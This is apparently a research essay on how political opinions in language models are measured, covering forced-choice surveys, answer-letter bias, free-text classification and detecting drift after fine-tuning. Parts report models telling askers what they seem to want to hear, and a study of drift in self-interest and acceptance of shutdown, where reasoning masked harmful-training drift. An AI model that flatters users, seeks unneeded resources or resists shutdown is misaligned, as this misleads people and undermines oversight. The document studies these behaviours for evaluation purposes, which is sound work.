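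To show what they do by default, ten models received all 62 propositions and the four options, but no instruction to pick one. An answer was valid if it chose a single option. Three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave only one. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 76 per cent of the propositions.

Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both sides. It refused to answer in only 6. Most of the invalid answers therefore had some content, but the test has no neutral option and no way to record that content.

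The next prompts added pressure, ranging from an instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. At least 81 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were valid, while GPT-4 hardly ever gave a valid answer. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the prompts that mentioned a lost job. A researcher who wants a score for every model therefore has to use more forceful prompts on some models than on others, or drop the models that don't give valid answers.

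Small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed the answers. For the two models that gave the most valid answers, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Those two points are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

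However, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. The wording changed how far each model leaned, but not in which direction.

### Letters and their order

Even when a model picks a letter, it may be responding to the letter and not to the answer beside it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Using first-token scoring, they asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly questionnaire. The questions cover facts about the respondent, such as their sex and whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

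People's answers are spread evenly on some of these questions and concentrated on others. The population divides almost evenly by sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" to the question about giving birth. If a model's probabilities depended on what the question was about, they should vary in the same way. But in the untuned models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined first, the probabilities were spread about equally widely on every question, and the spread differed much more between models than between questions.

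They then measured what they call A-bias, a tendency to choose whichever answer has the letter A. For a question with $k$ options,

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter A over all possible orders of the options. A model that paid no attention to the letters would score zero.

An invented example shows how a model's preference for option A can distort a survey result. A survey asks whether gun buyers should need a permit, yes or no. The model gives A a probability of .90 when A is "yes" and .70 when A is "no". The average probability of A is .80, so the A-bias, measured from .50, is .30. "Yes" gets .90 in the first order and .30 in the second, which averages to .60. A developer who used only the first order would report 90 per cent support for permits, although the content of the answers accounts for a much weaker preference.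 If the model had given A a probability of .90 in both orders, "yes" would average .50, and the apparent support would come entirely from the letter.

All the models showed substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the answer labelled "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in untuned ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the untuned models' answers became almost uniform on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but weren't consistently closer to the population's. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but they were closer to the census figures than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

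The census questions are an unfair test in one respect, because a language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread of probability may be as good an answer as any. Opinion questions are different, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. They found that models seem to represent a group better when the group's answers are more evenly divided. The same effect made the randomly answering model in the gun example look Republican.

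This suggests a new reading of Santurkar and colleagues' finding that the untuned models were closest to people on lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups' answers are also the closest to an even spread within their categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, give the answers furthest from an even spread in the categories of age and marital status. The representativeness scores may therefore reflect how divided each group is more than whose opinions the models had absorbed. Before the correction for option order, three instruction-tuned Llama models were exceptions to this pattern, and they were the ones trained with the most computing power.

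### What the model writes after the letter

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared six open models' first-token answers with what the models went on to write. They used 414 OpinionQA items about public issues and asked each one ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They took the letter with the highest probability as the first-token answer. To classify the written answers, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it was right 99 per cent of the time on new ones.

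The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and in 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion version. Some of these mismatches came from refusals. The smallest model refused about half the questions in writing, but first-token scoring still produced a highest-scoring option for many of them. In a considerable share of the mismatches, the model did not refuse but gave a written answer that differed from its highest-scoring option.

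Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt from Santurkar and colleagues' study that teaches the model the format by showing it a dummy question and answer. When the dummy answer was C, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's first token favoured C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt simply told the model to start with a single letter. Such an example can do little harm on an exam whose right answers the model knows, but an opinion question has no right answer to offset the influence of the letter the model has just seen.

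When the answer options were reordered, five of the six models changed their written answers less than their first-token answers. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), tested a wider range of perturbations and again found written answers more robust. Mistral was the only model it tested whose written and first-token answers matched, and for that model the two were about equally robust. Developers can therefore use the faster first-token scoring if it agrees with a sample of written answers.

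The 66 per cent figure comes from a small 2023 model, and current models may behave differently. Even within the Llama 2 family, the mismatch shrank quickly with model size. Models that reason before they answer raise another difficulty, because their first token begins the reasoning rather than giving a choice.

### Are newer models steadier?

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make later models more consistent. The evidence since then is mostly against this, at least for forced choice.

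Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 GlobalOpinionQA items. They changed only the presentation, either by reversing the answer scale or by asking for the text of the option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the average answer by more than .114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. If reversing the scale can move a model's answers by more than countries typically differ, a single survey is not enough to support the claim that the model "thinks like" one country rather than another.

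Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it values some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar pairs on a four-point scale with no neutral option and also found a ranking of countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair, and the ranking disappeared.

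This shows that the ranking depended on the format, but not what GPT-4o would do in practice. Choosing the midpoint every time could be an answering habit too, and a model with that habit might still favour one country when a task offers no neutral option. Khan and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken to show that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

The 2026 study *Navigating the digital spectrum* took a more systematic approach to the Political Compass Test. It covers eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and at three levels of quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. For each model and level, the researchers sampled 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format, option order and persona wording. They then divided the variation in a coordinate $C$ into two parts,

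$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big),$$

where $s$ is one combination of settings. The first part is the model's own indecision when the prompt stays the same. The second is how far its average position moves when the prompt changes, and a study that uses a single prompt can't see it at all. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all had a significant influence on the coordinates. Having the model reason in free text before it chose an option moved them too. Averaged over all the settings, most of the models still leaned libertarian-left.

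The same researchers worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a single relevant proposition shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. The economic score is easily disturbed because it depends on a few heavily weighted propositions. Its standard deviation is about 2 points when answers are purely random, so a single run could place a model that ignores the questions visibly to the left or right.

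If a researcher rotates the order of the options and averages the results, a model that answers at random scores at the centre, and so does one that always picks the first option. *Navigating the digital spectrum* therefore warns against calling the smallest models moderate just because they score near zero. They may respond very little to what the propositions mean.

Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems by dropping rating scales and asking models to choose between two things, many thousands of times. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices stay the same when the surrounding task changes. They gave five models the same pairs as bare questions, and again as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the task affected the models' choices far more than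 paraphrasing or randomness in the output did.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. Trhlik and colleagues ran 60 tests per model, one for each trait and pair of tasks, to see whether the choices differed between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, gave significantly different choices in 33 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, in 15. In a second experiment, on how much the models value different outcomes, the ranking of categories stayed broadly the same across tasks. But the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

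This sensitivity isn't always a defect, since a capable model might reasonably write differently for Reddit than for a school essay. But the bare question is also a context, so asking it doesn't reveal a view that is independent of context. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North on the bare question than they did on average.

### The alternative: classify what the model writes

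If the format is the problem, the obvious remedy is to let the model write freely. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance on each proposition in a blog post, podcast or similar format. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels at least 99 per cent of the time.

On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition, which suggests that the models agreed too readily when choosing an option, disagreed too readily when writing, or both. Röttger and colleagues noticed a general tendency to disagree in the free texts, and report that both models were more right-leaning and more libertarian in that format. But if every change is from agreement to disagreement, its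 political direction depends on how the proposition is worded. The free texts therefore show that the multiple-choice answers don't carry over to another format, but they are weaker evidence that the models are further right than those answers suggest.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it, checking whether the results hold when the prompts are reworded, and limiting any claim to that setting. The developer could then say that her model tends to support stricter gun laws when it helps users write opinion pieces, but not that it supports them in general.

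Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turned the free-text approach into a repeatable five-step measurement. They use "drift" for any change in the stances a model expresses during training, intended or not.

1. **Collect questions that people really ask.** They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values and other topics by people in 75 countries. They removed factual requests, turned statements into questions and sorted the result into 11 topics. Fifty questions from each topic make 550. One of them asks whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration.
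2. **Let the model answer freely.** It answers each question five times, with some randomness and a limit of 256 tokens.
3. **Classify the stance.** GPT-4o reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. The stance concerns the topic, so "yes" to closing the gates counts as opposition to immigration. Bhatia and colleagues use GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels, so an ambiguous answer can count partly as neutral and partly as support.
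4. **Average.** The average over the five answers and the 50 questions gives the model's position on a topic $T$ as three numbers, $v(T)_s$, one for each stance $s$.
5. **Repeat during training.** They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and put the same questions to each one.

The *drift magnitude* between an earlier checkpoint $t$ and a later one $t'$ is

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

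If the neutral share of a model's answers on immigration rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the drift magnitude for the neutral stance is .20. The *drift time* is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance's share comes within the margin of error (a 95 per cent confidence interval) of its highest or lowest level. A drift time of .10 means that the change was essentially complete a tenth of the way through training.

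Bhatia and colleagues applied this to four untuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on example answers from either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks and answers. After training on WildChat, the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration rose by .38, with a drift time of only .09. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by .01 and the supportive share by .15. Across the other models and topics, WildChat also generally led to more neutral answers and Alpaca to more supportive ones. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political positions.

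The next stage was preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With standard datasets, it did little to change the positions that fine-tuning had set. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, in which both answers mostly express the same values. When they built pairs whose answers differed in values, preference optimisation could change the model's stances, with results that depended on the algorithm.

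The Political Compass Test could not have detected the main effect of WildChat, because a model that had learned to stay neutral on immigration would have had to agree or disagree, or be left out of the results.

The approach has spread beyond universities. OpenAI built a free-text test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic built one in November. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) adds role-play. In one of its 20 scenarios, the user's city declares itself a sanctuary for immigrants and a friend says that "we must protect our neighbors". The scenario develops over four stages, with conflicting loyalties, a deadline and a final decision. Three other models score how strongly each response expresses ten political values and how firmly it commits to a position. On a scale from 0 to 5, commitment averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 during the role-play. Direct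 questions may therefore understate how firmly a model takes sides when a situation requires a decision, although a scenario that presses for a decision is also a mild kind of forced choice.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the survey format answer that free text moves the difficulty to the judge who scores it. *PoliticsBench* provides the clearest figures. Khetan and Khetan gave their three judges one plainly left-leaning response, one plainly right-leaning response and one balanced response. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the balanced response scored +15.5 on average. Seven of the eight models they tested averaged between about +25 and +39. If the judges score balanced text at about +15, their offset accounts for more than half of the lowest of those averages. One balanced response is too little to measure the offset precisely, but it shows that a score of zero can't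 be assumed to mean balance. The judges agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't rule out a shared lean.

The judge in *Value Drifts*, GPT-4o, also works by forced choice. It has to pick one of three labels, and the researchers read the result from its probabilities, much as in first-token scoring. Critics can reply that this is an easier task, because people can check whether a text supports immigration by reading it, as Bhatia and colleagues did for a sample of 100.

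A more damaging reply is that free text is unstable too. Röttger and colleagues found that different free-text prompts led GPT-3.5 to take opposite sides on 13 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format. They caution that the models' general tendency to disagree in free text may explain the improvement. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, tested whether text unrelated to politics would change the opinions models wrote. Before each proposition, they inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a musical genre or a US president. They used a smaller model to convert the written answers into Political Compass scores, and it matched a human reader in 91 per cent of a sample.

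The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. The paragraph about tables moved its economic score 1.19 points to the right, averaged over 40 combinations of wording. For comparison, Trump and Biden were about one point apart on that axis in the 2020 US election. Bottles and cups had almost the same effect as tables. The paragraph about sinks made the model almost a point more authoritarian, and in one answer it spoke as a sink and said it had no personal beliefs on moral matters. The paragraph about Trump had a much larger effect, 5.25 points to the right.

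The models were small, and the paragraphs about objects hardly affected Mistral. The prompts also pushed the models to give a single opinion, so they differed somewhat from what a user would write. Still, the result makes it hard to treat free text as the true opinion and survey answers as wrong when they differ from it, since both depend on what else is in the prompt.

A further objection is that generating and classifying answers takes more time and money than first-token scoring. Bhatia and colleagues had to generate and classify 2,750 answers for every checkpoint, and they say the price of GPT-4o limited them to 550 questions. D'Avenia and Basile generated 2,480 answers for each inserted paragraph to cover 62 propositions. Researchers could use the time saved by first-token scoring to repeat the questions in several orders and wordings.

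Free-text results are also hard to compare between studies. *Value Drifts* reports shares of three stances on 11 topics, while *PoliticsBench* reports a weighted score over ten values, and they use different judges. Neither includes answers from the public. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the Political Compass Test as "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison". But it accepts much of the critics' case when it says its results should be read as positions on that test, not as unconstrained political reasoning.

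The same paper cites David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across many political tests. This is the defenders' best evidence that a single reading contains some information. The wordings in Röttger and colleagues' experiment and the 300 settings in *Navigating the digital spectrum* support it, since the size of the lean varied widely but its usual direction stayed the same. A shared answering habit could still produce a shared direction, because these tests give agreement itself a political meaning.

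In one of the 12 articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, Jochen Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of the Political Compass Test with the propositions negated. If the model had merely been agreeing with whatever it read, it should have crossed to the other side of the chart. It stayed on the libertarian left but landed much closer to the centre, so a tendency to agree had probably exaggerated the lean without creating it.

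## The case for comparing answers before and after an edit, and what distorts the comparison

Some researchers accept that a single set of survey answers is a poor guide to a model's opinions, but think that comparing answers before and after an edit can still show how those opinions changed. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy still shows how much weight someone has lost. Similarly, if a model favours the letter A equally before and after an edit, that preference cancels out when the developer subtracts one set of answers from the other.

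Treat the reading on one item as the sum of the model's view $v$, the effect of its answering habits $b$, and chance $e$. With a prime for the values after the edit, the observed change is

$$r' - r = (v' - v) + (b' - b) + (e' - e).$$

The difference between a model's survey answers before and after an edit combines the change in its opinions, which the developer wants to measure, with random variation and the effect of any change in its answering habits. The random variation shrinks as she asks more questions, and she can measure it by testing an unchanged model twice. That test can't show whether the edit changed the model's answering habits, because an unchanged model has the same habits both times.

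### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to account for chance when measuring changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Studies of these tendencies often report two rates, such as misalignment rising from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, without reporting how much two runs of the same model would differ. Kaplan calculates that detecting that rise would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

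His basic unit is a *stem*, a question designed to reveal one disposition. A second model writes six paraphrases of each stem. Thirty stems (180 paraphrases) test self-interest, meaning whether the tested model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The battery also has 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. The tested model replies in its own words, and Llama 3.3 70B sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as aligned.

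A model is likely to answer paraphrases of the same question similarly, so six paraphrases don't provide six independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore resamples by stem. He draws 30 stems at random from the 30, allowing repeats and keeping each stem's paraphrases together, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results over 10,000 draws gives the confidence interval. In one comparison, the correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance, which is equivalent to losing two-thirds of the replies.

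For the null test, every version of a model answers every question twice. Across 40 combinations of model, training and settings, the average difference between the two sets of self-interest scores was 0.6 percentage points, though the gap in a single combination was typically about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

A test that finds no drift in an unchanged model might be unable to detect any drift, so Kaplan also created drift of known strength. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He measured drift against the version trained entirely on correct advice, which serves as a control edit.

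When Kaplan found no significant drift, he calculated how large the drift could still be. His bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent confidence interval. One comparison gave a drift of −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. Another gave −4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so even a nine-point drift remains possible. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the first supports a claim that little changed.

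### When reasoning hides the shift

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. The table shows the drift in self-interest in percentage points, where negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers than after the control edit.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
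|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on three-quarters harmful data looked the same as the control with reasoning on, but it gave aligned answers 30 points less often with reasoning off. In a separate run with 75 per cent harmful data, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished.

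He also checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a selfish position and then giving a respectable answer, which happened in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to influence the answer again. Part of the effect is a ceiling, because reasoning raised even the control's share of aligned answers from 84 to 97 per cent and left less room for differences. But a drift of 30 points would still have been visible.

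These results come from one reasoning model with nine billion parameters, and mostly from one training run per dose. The versions with reasoning turned on ran on different rented servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. A developer who tests the old and new models on different servers could mistake this variation for drift.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that steering a base model in a partisan direction changed its responses to political prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions kept giving balanced answers under the same steering. An internal partisan score shifted identically in both models, but necessarily so, because the score depends only on the direction and size of the steering. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still produce balanced text when steered, but it is weak evidence that the model has a hidden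 partisan view.

Kaplan's finding matters for the choice between first-token scoring, which leaves out reasoning, and repeated sampling, which can include it. If reasoning also hides changes of opinion, the two methods could give different results on whether an edit caused drift, and each could be right about the setting it measures. The developer should run her battery with reasoning on and off.

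### From safety questions to opinion polls

Kaplan tested safety questions, not opinions, so the claim that his method also works for polls is an inference. A question about gun law has no right answer, but this is only a small obstacle, because the developer can track support for stricter laws the way Kaplan tracked aligned answers.

The scoring carries over less easily. Kaplan argues that a scoring model's biases cancel if it rates both versions of the tested model, unless the change is entirely of a kind it can't detect. That argument is weaker for an edit that makes the model more agreeable. The edited model writes more warmly, and a judge that mistakes warmth for support would rate the two versions differently even if their views were the same. First-token scoring avoids the judge but makes the null test almost meaningless. The same model should give the same probabilities for the same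 prompt, so the difference will be close to zero however unreliable the question is. To make the test useful, the developer would have to change the wording or the order of the options between the two runs.

A researcher would also need paraphrases, because OpinionQA has one wording per item. Paraphrases are harder to write for opinion questions than for safety questions, since changing "somewhat stricter" to "a little tighter" may change the question's meaning.

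Kaplan advises avoiding questions on which the model starts near the top or bottom of the scale. This advice is also hard to follow, because many tuned models give one option almost all the probability.

His preliminary run supports reporting results by topic. Harmful training changed the overall score across seven dispositions by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Averaging a poll over guns, taxes and family life could hide a change in the same way.

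### How small a change can a battery detect?

The smallest detectable change, in Kaplan's definition, is the one that a test would find 80 per cent of the time while giving false alarms 5 per cent of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent). If the changes on individual items have a standard deviation $s$, a battery of $n$ independent items can detect an average change of

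$$2.8 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ is .25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if correlation between the items triples the variance, as it did in Kaplan's worst case.

| Battery | Items | Detectable change, independent items | Detectable change, correlated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | 62 | .09 | .15 |
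| One topic in a large poll | 100 | .07 | .12 |
| OpinionQA | 1,506 | .02 | .03 |

The Political Compass Test would usually miss an average shift of five percentage points, but OpinionQA would usually detect it. The last column is probably more realistic for a poll, because one change of view on gun ownership could affect dozens of OpinionQA's gun questions. These figures also apply only to the average change, which is zero if half the items move up and half move down by the same amount, however many items the survey has.

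Looking at topics separately solves that problem in part, but increases the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the developer tests 15 topics, each at the 5 per cent level, and the edit has changed nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} = 0.54.$$

She would be more likely than not to report drift in an unchanged model. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 15, so that each topic is tested at the 0.33 per cent level. This raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.8, and the smallest detectable change for a topic of 100 independent items from .07 to just over .09. Alternatively, she can name one or two topics in advance, such as gun law, and treat apparent drift on other topics as something to check with new questions.

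### When the edit changes how the model answers

Asking more questions does not reduce the second bracket, the change in answering habits. It can make the problem worse, because with 1,506 items a slight change in a habit becomes statistically significant.

An agreeableness edit is most likely to strengthen a model's readiness to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect in people is around 10 per cent.

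More acquiescence would affect results on the Political Compass Test because its statements are unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 by hand. Agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of them and the left-wing answer to 20, and the other 6 aren't political. If an edit made the model 10 percentage points more likely to agree with each statement without changing its views, it would agree on average with 3.6 more right-coded statements and 2 more left-coded ones, a net increase of 1.6 right-leaning answers.

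Almost all of this falls on the social axis, where Törnberg and Schimmel count 25 right-coded statements and 10 left-coded ones. The agreeable model would look slightly more authoritarian, by an amount that depends on the test's unpublished weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* counts 43 statements on the social axis. If the axis's 20 points were spread evenly over them, the net gain of 1.5 right-leaning answers would shift the score by about 0.7 points if every changed answer went from one extreme to the other, and by less for milder changes. This shift is small compared with the usual leftward lean of language models, but the drift from an edit may be no larger.

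The coding also casts doubt on the usual reading of Hartmann's experiment, in which GPT-3.5 moved towards the centre when the statements were negated. If agreement mostly counts as right-wing, a tendency to agree should have pulled the original score to the right and the negated score to the left, moving GPT-3.5 away from the centre. GPT-3.5 may instead have handled the negations badly.

On another set of questions, the same agreeableness edit could push the score to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel put the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the asker was unidentified, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and with a progressive asker it rose to between 85 and 93 per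 cent. On a set of 30 questions, they also asked the models which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time.

If agreeableness training makes a model more likely to tell people what they seem to want to hear, its answers to Pew's questions could move left while its Political Compass score moves right. Such a contradiction would be a good reason to suspect this habit. The developer can also measure the habit directly by having the model, before and after the edit, answer one user who says they are conservative and another who says they are progressive. If its answers to the two users differ more after the edit, the model has become more accommodating.

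A preference for socially approved answers would distort the comparison in a similar way. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares left- and right-leaning respondents in large surveys of people. On every item where one answer was clearly more socially approved, that answer was the more left-leaning one, though the strength of the link varied widely. A model that became more likely to give approved answers would therefore seem to have moved left.

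### Two tests of the objection

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal and colleagues compared political training data with neutral data. They fine-tuned four open models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four tasks, each with a neutral dataset and a political one. The pairs were film reviews and news articles for classification; mathematics problems and political questions for question answering; general and political conversations; and summaries of scientific papers and of political news. They then gave every version the Political Compass Test under ten wordings of the prompt.

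Neutral training significantly shifted the social score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and political training did in 13. Each significantly shifted the economic score in 11. Training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points, while training on political questions moved it by 0.4. The 3.2-point shift is about three times the distance between Biden and Trump on that axis in 2020.

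This strongly supports the objection. A developer who compared her edited model only with the original would have mistaken shifts like these for the effect of her data. However, Kamal and colleagues also conclude that the content of the training data makes no difference, which their own results don't support. A count of significant shifts ignores their direction. General conversations moved Mistral's social score 2.1 points one way, and political conversations moved it half a point the other way. Twelve of the 15 listed comparisons between a neutral and a political version on the social axis show a significant difference at the 1 per cent level.

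Some of those differences may come from randomness in training. Kamal and colleagues repeated one fine-tune with three random seeds, but they report the quality of the resulting summaries, not the political scores. It is also unclear which way the political data should have pushed a model, since the news articles, for example, came from the left, right and centre.

Owen Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* has a clearer prediction. Terry fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-32B on each of two training sets, which had just under 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. The answers were teams from coastal states in one set and teams from the South in the other. He expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative, and he tested this by asking both versions nine political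 questions with answers from 0 to 9.

The two edited versions changed in similar ways. For eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single number, while both edited versions spread theirs across more numbers. Both expressed more support for abortion and for the Second Amendment, which protects gun ownership. Both also occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original was almost certain to give 9. When asked to explain a 1, the Southern version sometimes defended it and sometimes took it back ("My response should have been a 9"). In one reply it justified the 1 with an argument for gay marriage, that "Marriage equality is a basic human right".

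Terry offers two explanations, both about answering habits. The original model usually denies having opinions, so training on a hundred blunt preferences may have taught it to state opinions of some kind. Or the training may have damaged the model, in which case the wider spread is noise. The two versions differ only in which teams they support, so each is a control for the other, and their shared movement can't be due to the politics of either region.

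There is no null test, though, and no version trained on neutral answers. A model trained to give equally short factual answers, such as the names of capital cities, would help separate the two explanations. If its political answers were also scattered, the damage explanation would be more plausible.

A shared answering habit can't explain every published shift. Graham and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics and another on left-leaning ones, and the two moved apart. A habit that both had learned would have moved them in the same direction.

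### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

For a control edit, the agreeableness developer would use the same prompts, number of examples and training settings, but with replies that are neither warm nor cold. If both edits move support for stricter gun laws by eight points, she has no reason to attribute the shift to the agreeable content. For steering, a random direction of the same strength serves as a similar control.

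The control may have effects of its own. Training on Kaplan's correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. Content meant to be balanced can also lean politically, as Econ-Balanced may have. It is therefore worth testing the unedited model too, and training each version more than once.

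The bigger problem for this developer is that neutral replies don't teach a model to agree, so subtracting the control's shift removes the general effects of fine-tuning but leaves all the extra acquiescence that the trait produced. To correct for this, she needs reversed items, which pair each statement with its political opposite.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a set of these from 89 statements in the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 wrote the opposites and one of the researchers checked them. A model that agrees with both versions of a statement doesn't count as biased. Suppose a model agrees with left-coded statements with probability $p_L$ and with their right-coded opposites with probability $p_R$, so that its lean is $p_L - p_R$. An edit then makes it agree automatically on a share $a$ of occasions and answer as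 before on the rest. Its new lean is

$$[a + (1-a)p_L] - [a + (1-a)p_R] = (1-a)(p_L - p_R).$$

If a model agrees with a statement with probability .80 and with its reverse with probability .20, its lean is the difference, .60. If $a$, the rate at which it agrees regardless of content, is .10, the probabilities become .82 and .28 and the lean falls to .54. Reversed items therefore remove the false move to the right but leave a smaller false move towards the centre. The developer can estimate $a$ from opposed statements on harmless subjects, such as whether tea is better than coffee, provided that $a$ is the same for those subjects as for political ones such as guns.

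Writing true opposites is difficult. One of the original statements says that it is good to have a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Its opposite calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the voters, which many people on both sides would endorse. Reversing a statement also doesn't correct for habits that depend on the content of an answer. A model that favours the socially approved answer will agree with one version and disagree with the other, just as it would if it held the view.

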